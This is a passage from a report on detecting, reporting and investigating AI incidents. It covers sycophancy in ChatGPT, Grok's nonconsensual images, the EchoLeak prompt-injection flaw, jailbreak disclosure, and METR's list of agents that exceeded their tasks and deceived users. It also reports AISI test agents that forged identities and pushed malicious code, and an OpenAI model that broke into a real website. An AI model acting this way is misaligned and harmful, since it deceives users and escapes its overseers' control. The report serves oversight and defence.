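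Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in the system's first three years or so on the market, and at least 100 after the manufacturer added AI. The AI may be to blame, but the counts alone cannot show this because they don't include the number of operations, which hospitals have.

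The FDA launched a new public database in March 2026 and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May, publishing them in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication will make patterns easier to spot, but it won't supply dates or locations missing from the reports.

### What an agent has permission to do

A doctor can ignore a sepsis model's advice, but an agent acts by itself, so its permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. Withholding access to a database is a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to touch it, because a model can disregard an instruction.

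If an agent deletes data, the backups determine how long the damage lasts. An investigator should examine permissions and backups separately from the model's error, and ask what access the agent had and who decided on it. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better permission systems for AI agents third in importance among its proposals for AI security.

### Plans to make before anything fails

Three recent sets of guidance help deployers prepare. The simplest is the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies. Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Every system therefore needs a short-term containment plan, written before it goes live, that sets out what to do with it during those weeks.

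Switching the AI system off is not always a good plan. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model could not run both versions silently for comparison, because they depended on the alerts for patient care. A containment plan for a sepsis model would have to name a replacement, such as nurses screening patients by hand, and ensure that enough nurses are on duty to do it. Brennen also lists nine topics for a wider response policy, including who makes decisions during an incident, how to reproduce the failure, when to keep watching and when to step in, and how to preserve the affected system and its data.

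The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, concentrates on two things an AI system should make possible. Observability is how well an organisation can follow what the system did and why, and controllability is how well it can limit the damage. An organisation that can stop the system but has little observability can't tell which part failed, so it tends to shut down more than it needs to.

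To improve observability, the institute recommends tracing which documents a system retrieved, which outside services it called and how it reached its decisions. To improve controllability, it recommends ways to isolate the smallest faulty part, for example by switching to another model, cutting one connection or removing one contaminated file. The controls should also be separate from the AI system, so they still work when it misbehaves.

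In an invented example from the book, a factory's planning agent reads a report containing a hidden command and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer insists that the model is normal, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the factory lacks the records to find the cause. In the improved version, an automatic control blocks the shipment and leaves the agent's other work running. The example describes the goal well, but it is not evidence that the controls work. The book also proposes that AI judge and contain incidents without waiting for people, which would add another system that could fail.

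The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, addresses the question of who is responsible for each part. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. It then assigns duties in each layer. For example, suppose a prompt injection attack makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data:

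- The model provider answers for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it.
- The platform provider answers for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits the spread.
- The application developer answers for filtering inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to data.
- The deployer answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may see, and having a response procedure.

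This is more useful than arguing over who is at fault, because each company can check its own part at once. For agents, CoSAI makes application developers responsible for building a way for people to intervene and deployers accountable for the rules and training on when to use it. The framework calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, but its tables mark many of the customer's duties as "shared". It also leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts, so a deployer that wants its supplier to do any of this has to put it in the contract.

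### What a small deployer can manage

A hospital group can follow all three documents more easily than a small business can. Suppose the appliance retailer in the heater case has twelve employees, none of whom knows much about AI, and it can see the agent's conversations but not the model's logs or the software firm's.

CoSAI's playbook would ask this shop to set up a governance committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers, which would take half the staff. The playbook also allows 30 days for assessment and 90 for implementation, including exercises and training. The shop can't do this, but its owner can turn the list of duties into questions for the software firm before signing a contract.

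For a ready-made product, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for the documents the system retrieves. But only the retailer knows which of its pages are current. A sensible contract would therefore require the retailer to mark out-of-date pages and the software firm to ensure that the agent does not treat them as current.

The Japanese framework is aimed partly at small organisations and suggests they do what is realistic. The shop can't carry out most of the framework's recording functions because the software firm runs the agent. But if the agent issues refunds through the shop's own payment account, the owner can withdraw that access and leave the rest of the agent running. Without logs the shop can't know which part is at fault, so it should accept that it will sometimes switch off more than necessary.

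In-Q-Tel's containment plan fits the shop best because it can be a single page. It should list two people who can switch the agent off, including at weekends, and specify what customers will see instead, such as a phone number and a list of current recalls. It should also require staff to save the conversations and relevant web pages before changing anything, and to ask the software firm the same day to preserve its logs. To support this, the contract has to provide someone at the firm who answers at weekends, notice of model changes, and a right to the logs after an incident.

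The shop also needs a dated list of its own changes to instructions, permissions, web pages and staff training. Keeping the list takes almost no effort, and nobody further up the supply chain can reconstruct it later. A short set of test questions would help, with correct answers written by someone who knows the products. An employee could ask the agent these questions after every notice of a model update, and every week in case the model is updated without notice. Whenever the shop publishes a recall, it should add a question about that product to the set and keep it there.

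The shop could have discovered the bad advice without any access to the model by asking the AI system one question about the heater on Monday morning, before opening. To find out why the answer had changed, the shop would still have to send the software firm the conversation, the time and the recall notice.

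## What do users and other affected people notice?

Suppose nobody at the retailer asks the agent about the heater on Monday morning. The forty bad answers then pass through three companies' systems without setting off an alarm, because every request succeeded and every reply was prompt and polite. The customer whose lodger has a burn is the first to realise that something is wrong.

Monitoring software looks for things like errors, delays and forbidden content, so it can miss a harmful answer that looks normal. It also can't detect what happens after a user closes the chat. A customer might follow a chatbot's instructions to reset a heater at noon, and the heater might overheat at midnight. A lodger in the same home could also be harmed, but has no account and no conversation to flag. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are spread so thinly that neither providers nor deployers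 may be able to detect them. Finding these harms depends on the people affected, who may send a bug report, go to the police or talk to a journalist.

### What monitors miss

The most detailed figures come from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They identified generative AI incidents by service name or by words such as "GPT" in the incident title, and compared them with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They also labelled a smaller set of severe incidents by hand to study symptoms and causes.

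People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents (the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite), compared with 13.7% of other incidents. Automated monitors caught the rest. The reports came from Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, and the study does not separate the two, so users must have caught less than 38.3% of the generative AI incidents.

Most of these incidents were also service failures rather than harms. Among the severe ones, 49.8% involved poor performance and 35.7% involved failed deployments. The other 14.5% were what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, in which the service returns a bad answer without reporting an error. This group includes low-quality responses and faults in content filters, which can let harmful material through or block harmless requests. It most closely matches the heater case, and users often identified these incidents.

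Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service, and the monitors were less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 for other services. Microsoft has probably improved both the services and the monitors since early 2024, so the share of incidents that people report may have fallen.

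Software that recognises a wrong answer is harder to write. A company can have the model judge its own answers, train a second model on examples that people have labelled, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Chen and colleagues consider none of these methods cheap or fully effective. The third would have given the heater agent a perfect score, because the agent gave the same bad advice forty times.

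### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Asking users to rate answers doesn't solve the problem either, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

- Automated tests on stored questions generally looked good.
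- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results over its testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

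The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests and the training both used thumbs-up ratings. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-ups, along with other measures such as how much people use the model, so a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

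The public quickly noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up, for example, shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but a user with a delusion may like having it confirmed. A written complaint can explain what was wrong with the answer and what the user did next.

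OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was fully in use for about three days before the withdrawal began, on a service with 500 million weekly users. Anthropic took weeks to trace its 2025 faults, but OpenAI's task was easier because it could remove the whole update without knowing which part caused the problem. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up but has not published the number of complaints, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed compared with internal signals.

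OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to give some updates first to users who volunteer to give feedback.

The company also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it gave little information about the changes in its release notes. Complaints are less useful when users don't know that a model has changed, because they can't say whether the trouble began with the change.

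### Sexualised images made with Grok

ChatGPT's users could read the answers that might harm them, but many of the people harmed by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had not made the requests themselves. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

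Victims and other users drew attention to Grok's sexualized images. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes how Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and assumed that it would refuse. By 2 January Reuters had found more than 20 cases of people digitally stripped of clothing, and French ministers had reported Grok's content to prosecutors, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images* (2026). Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reports that Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards".

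Neither X's usual measures of success nor its formal risk assessments revealed the problem with the images. On 6 January the company's head of product announced the highest engagement in its history and did not mention them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

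Outsiders measured the scale of Grok's sexualized image generation. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers the first days. On 22 January, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, each published a larger estimate. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes both, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives more of CCDH's figures.

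| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million; 101 in the sample showed children, or about 23,000 in total |

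All three used AI models to classify the images. Their results differ partly because they used different definitions. CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. None of the three could tell from a picture whether the person had consented. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The problem was still clearly huge. Grok's output had grown fourteenfold from the 311,762 images it posted in the previous nine days. X could have seen this growth in its own data before any outsider did.

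Bouchaud also found that in 97.5% of the replies that tagged Grok, the person tagging it had not written the original post. This figure covers every kind of request, and perhaps only a quarter of the mentions asked for images, so it doesn't measure how many people had their photos altered by strangers. But it shows how often the person in a photo would have been a bystander to the request. A reporting tool that works only inside a user's own conversation with Grok would not help a bystander.

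Outsiders could count these images only because Grok posted them in public. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it stopped Grok's X account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their article, people could still make sexual images privately through Grok's own app and website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse imagery, had linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

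### What the victims could not find out

Yukari learned of the requests because X notified her. People whose images circulate in private may find out only by chance, or never. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images that a man had made from their photos. According to the legal website FindLaw, an anonymous Instagram user alerted one of them, who went to the police. The police investigation uncovered images of the other two.

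The teenagers could not tell which system had produced the pictures. Huo (2026) reports in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the images carried no label showing that they came from AI. The man had used an unnamed app, and the plaintiffs relied on law enforcement for their claim that it ran on xAI's technology. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that they later added Stability AI to the suit, alleging that the app used the company's image tools. Even with help from lawyers and the police, they took months to name both companies, and no court has yet established which model made which images.

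Another plaintiff, a woman in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn one photo of her at about age 11 into some 7,000 sexual images and videos. She couldn't report them because she didn't know about them, but the company had his requests. According to the complaint, it sent a single tip to the US centre that collects such reports, without any of the images. It also allegedly withheld the man's IP address, which could have helped identify him, even after officials asked for it several times. SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. The centre says many companies' reports lack the information needed to act, because the law does not require companies to include it.

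### What makes a report useful

A report should help its recipient find the event, reproduce it and judge how serious it was. The table shows what the report would need to include in the heater case.

| Detail | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and time zone | Monday, 10:40, London | Finding the log entry and comparing it with recent changes |
| Product and version | The shop's chat agent; model version if shown | Choosing the right system to test |
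| Conversation identifier | The code at the end of the chat | Finding the full record and its settings |
| Prompt and answer | "The warning light is on", with the full reply | Repeating the exchange |
| Consequence | The heater overheated that night and burned a lodger | Deciding how urgent the case is |

Most users don't know the version or the identifier, so the product should attach both when someone presses the report button. It can also record the time. The consequence is the only item that has to come from the user or the affected person, and it may become clear days later. A form should ask for it and let people add to their report afterwards, but the thumbs-down button in a typical chatbot does neither.

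People who have never used the system need a way to report an image without an account or a conversation identifier. They can supply a link to the image or post, the date they found it, and the original photo if they recognise it. For sexual images of children, they should send the link and not a copy, because possessing or forwarding such images is a crime in many countries. The company then has to trace the image to the request that produced it, which is much easier if its images carry a hidden mark of origin. In March 2026, Huo reported that Google and OpenAI added such marks and that xAI did not.

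An EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Victims can complain to the relevant authority or go to court, and there is a complaint tool for the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What a company should do with a report

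The company's first job is to stop the harm and save the evidence, in that order if it can't do both at once. For the heater, this means taking the agent offline and copying the conversation before any party's storage period ends. For an abusive image, it means removing the post while keeping the image, the prompt and the account details under restricted access for investigators.

The company should then look for other people with the same problem. The retailer can search its logs for everyone who asked about the warning light, because the other thirty-nine still own a heater that could overheat. Calling them would probably prevent more injuries than finding the root cause, and the retailer can do it the same day.

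Incidents reported by people are also more likely to go to the wrong team first. In the Microsoft data, engineers reassigned 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected, and took longer to resolve the ones people reported. This is partly because automatic alerts often include the name of the failing service and a link to a troubleshooting guide. A good report form can provide similar information by asking which product was involved and attaching the technical details.

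The Claude Code complaints of 2026 suggest that staff should take a user's description of what happened seriously but treat the user's explanation of why it happened as a guess. If a user's account points to the model or to another company's component, whoever receives it should pass it on with the evidence. The company should tell the person who reported the problem what it found, if only so that they know whether to keep using the product.

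Platforms need to handle users' reports effectively as well as quickly. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it would review UK users' reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was taking down illegal material. Ofcom is also examining how easily users could report the Grok images and how X handled those reports. As of 14 October it had not reached a decision.

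### How far to trust reports

In the Microsoft data, 6.6% of the generative AI incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those detected by monitors. Raw complaints from the public probably include more false alarms, because some of the people reporting were engineers and support staff may have filtered out weak complaints before they became incidents. A company can deal with false alarms by checking each report against its logs and giving priority to serious consequences and to complaints that share a time or a version.

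The people who complain are also not a random sample of those affected, because they have to notice the problem, know where to report it and believe that reporting it is worth the effort. Companies' responses may add another bias. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantive responses than individual users do, though only 48 of the incidents they studied had any response. A company should therefore use complaints to discover what to look for, then estimate how common it is from a random sample rather than from the number of complaints, as CCDH did with Grok's images. Even plenty of data from ordinary users doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, as happened with the ratings for GPT-4o.

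People can report an AI failure only if they know that AI was involved. The Tennessee teenagers had to learn this from others, and the lodger may think that the heater was simply faulty. Labels on AI-generated images and clear notices on chatbots would help, but someone who makes abusive images can choose a tool that adds no label. It would be better for those who receive complaints to check whether AI was involved than to expect victims to recognise it. When the lodger complains about a burn, the retailer's staff can ask whether anyone had sought advice about the heater and where that advice came from. A product-safety authority could add the same question to its injury form, which would catch cases where neither the victim nor the shop had thought of the chatbot.

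## What do independent evaluators and outside researchers add?

Outsiders can help with incident response by finding flaws early. An outside researcher who tested other shops' agents, for example, might find the heater fault before it burned anyone else. Outsiders can also reproduce a reported failure and check whether the company's explanation of it is right. They may be able to find a flaw using only a customer account, but they need the company's own records to check its explanation.

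### Levels of access

Evaluators usually describe access in terms of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- *Black-box access* lets an evaluator send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with the reasoning trace.
- *Grey-box access* adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to possible words, and lets the evaluator train it further on other data.
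- *White-box access* opens the internals fully, including the activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access, the same as ordinary users. This makes some tests unreliable, because a product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and request limits can leave too few results to calculate a failure rate. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), though, outside researchers and users often see behaviour in public use that may never appear in a company's controlled tests.

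Even evaluators with white-box access to a model can miss the cause of an incident if it lies outside the model, as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 did.

| Contribution | Access it takes | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Use of the product, and permission to test it | Why the protections failed; whether anyone has already exploited the flaw |
| Reproducing a failure | The same version, settings and tools, and enough requests for many runs | Which change caused it |
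| Checking an explanation | The model, full logs, change history, training data and staff | Whatever the company did not record |

### EchoLeak, found from outside

Outside researchers needed little access to discover the flaw known as EchoLeak. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's messages and files, pass private data to an attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and it was announced publicly on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected any customers, and thanked Aim for reporting it responsibly.

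The repair took nearly five months, which Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, thought was very long for such a problem. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but held it back after its engineers found more flaws in May. An earlier attempt to block the attack separately in each affected app had failed. By contrast, OpenAI fixed a different agent flaw within days after the security firm Zenity reported it in June 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

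Aim kept a serious flaw in Copilot secret while Microsoft worked on a fix, so customers went on using the product without knowing about it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is standard in computer security. Secrecy was justified here because customers couldn't have fixed Copilot themselves and an early announcement would have helped attackers.

Aim could tell which protections its email had got past, but not why the model followed instructions in a stranger's email. The cause might have been in the model's training, its system prompt, or the code that put outside email next to a company's own documents. Ezell and colleagues noted that the public advisories left out the records that could help settle this. Reddy and Gujral, who teach the case in detail, had to rely largely on Aim's published account. Outsiders also could not establish whether anyone had used the flaw before Aim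 found it, because only Microsoft and its customers had logs to search. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had.

### Reproducing a reported failure

When an independent team reproduces a failure, it rules out a faked screenshot and makes a one-off glitch much less likely. This matters most when the company says that nothing is wrong.

The team handling a report first has to identify the system involved. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

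The team also needs to try an attack many times. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the full attack succeeded about 50% of the time, so anyone who tried to repeat it only once would have had about an even chance of missing the problem. But dozens of attempts look like abuse, and a company may suspend the account.

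### Checking the company's explanation

A company whose AI system fails has most of the evidence about the failure, but it may be honest and still wrong about the cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, described what an outside investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would run every model involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough check, they would also remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changed.

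OpenAI's goblin problem, in which a model habitually mentioned creatures in its answers, shows why the last two steps matter. An outsider with the training data could count how often the training score favoured answers with creatures in them. An experiment that left out that score could show whether it caused the habit.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Few companies have let outsiders do anything close to this. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. OpenAI has since brought in METR to assess how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

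### METR's 44 incidents

An evaluator that works with several companies can compare their failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, and adds new cases to the list as it finds them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

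| Where METR found the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of models that companies had shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests and risks | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even if they looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

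That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges there may be far more serious incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

The collection also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and chose the most interesting ones after a quick review. It can't be used to rank companies either. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, but probably in part because it publishes so much about its models' failures. The severity scores also need some caution, since METR had Claude Opus 4.7 assign them and that model was the agent in seven of the cases.

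The list is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. A developer can check its own logs for the same kinds of behaviour, and a deployer can ask its supplier whether anyone has checked. Companies disclosed 26 of the 44 cases themselves, which suggests outsiders still learn about most agent failures only when a developer decides to report them.

### One report for every company affected

Someone who finds a flaw in one model has often found it in several, since developers use similar data and designs. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at more than a dozen institutions proposed a disclosure system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

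- A standard flaw report, with rules for good-faith research such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
- A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow those rules.
- A coordination centre that passes reports to the companies affected and tracks what they do about them.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems the next year and found them hard to combine. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

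Researchers built FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool sends the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. Everyone else answers at least six questions and can answer up to 30. The tool then suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get the report, and the reporter chooses among them.

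This would save a lot of work for a researcher who found that five shops' agents ignored recall notices. The researcher could file one report naming the model, and the tool would add the model's developer to the list of recipients. But the tool could not identify other shops that use the same agent, because only the software firm has its client list. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through a supply chain to future work, and they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that the tool was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

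### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Companies have adopted parts of this system, mainly for security problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, looked at how developers handle jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their account of the companies' terms as of August 2026 is still useful:

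| Company | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid programme for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Acceptance into the programme and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons | Paid programme for the same risks | Same |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5, open to anyone | Reporter must agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
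| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of their security programmes | Reporters must use general feedback tools or email, where these exist |

Google is a little more open than the table suggests. Longpre and colleagues found that its security programme accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, though content violations go elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they found no way to describe a method of attack and received no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper also emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model gave instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

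Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that could enable cyberattacks comes closest to the 2025 proposal. It requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Anthropic kept much stricter terms for jailbreaks involving weapons, so the level of danger does not seem to explain the difference.

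Legal protection for outside researchers has advanced less. An earlier study summarised by Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading developers fully protected them. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith tests as authorised, take no legal action and relax some terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. The retailer in the heater case could therefore authorise tests of its own agent, but a researcher would probably still need the model developer's permission to attack the underlying model.

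These programmes also suit security flaws better than accidents. The heater agent gave bad advice without any attacker or jailbreak, so a security team might well reject a report about it. Someone who finds such a fault needs a channel that accepts reports of any harmful behaviour.

### Government evaluators

Governments have obtained some of the deepest access to AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and shares its findings with their developers. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, a model with some restrictions removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning traces of its safety monitors. It also turned off account bans for AISI's testers and met with them about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI says it fixed problems in its software, enforcement and classifiers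 as a result. OpenAI also fixed two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, which took one business day.

OpenAI wrote this account and chose the examples, but it includes specific flaws and repairs, along with AISI's own view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Repeated testing probably explains much of the improvement, because AISI could attack each new version and see whether the repair worked, which a researcher who sends a company one email can't do.

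Britain cannot count on this access in every case. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all voluntarily giving AISI their main new models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out a law requiring pre-deployment testing.

Evaluators can also cause incidents. In July 2026 AISI tested agents on simulated networks, with access to the open internet and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent created false identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

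UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). AISI had told the agents which networks to attack but not what they could do on the open internet, and it considers this a possible cause.

The testing firm Irregular meant to keep its tests offline, but a wrong setting connected them to the internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

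In both cases the evaluator was also the deployer. It chose the agent's permissions, held the logs and had to warn the people affected. Evaluators who run risky tests therefore need the same preparations as other deployers, such as hospitals or shops, including a containment plan and a list of whom to call. Publishing the failure, as AISI did, also lets other testers check their own systems for it.

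### Who controls the access

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems, including one in which someone stole a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held a company's unreleased models would be a much more valuable target. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, worked with specialists to match each type of access with its security risks. Some risks are fairly simple to address. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of a team inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices, so that no copy leaves the building.

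Secrecy about the terms of access is harder to justify. Most evaluators work under individual confidential contracts, and the developer can influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. Some also depend on the developer for money. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model, and readers can't tell whether that worry affected the report. Evaluators should at least state who paid them, what they asked to see, what the developer refused, and whether the developer could change the text.

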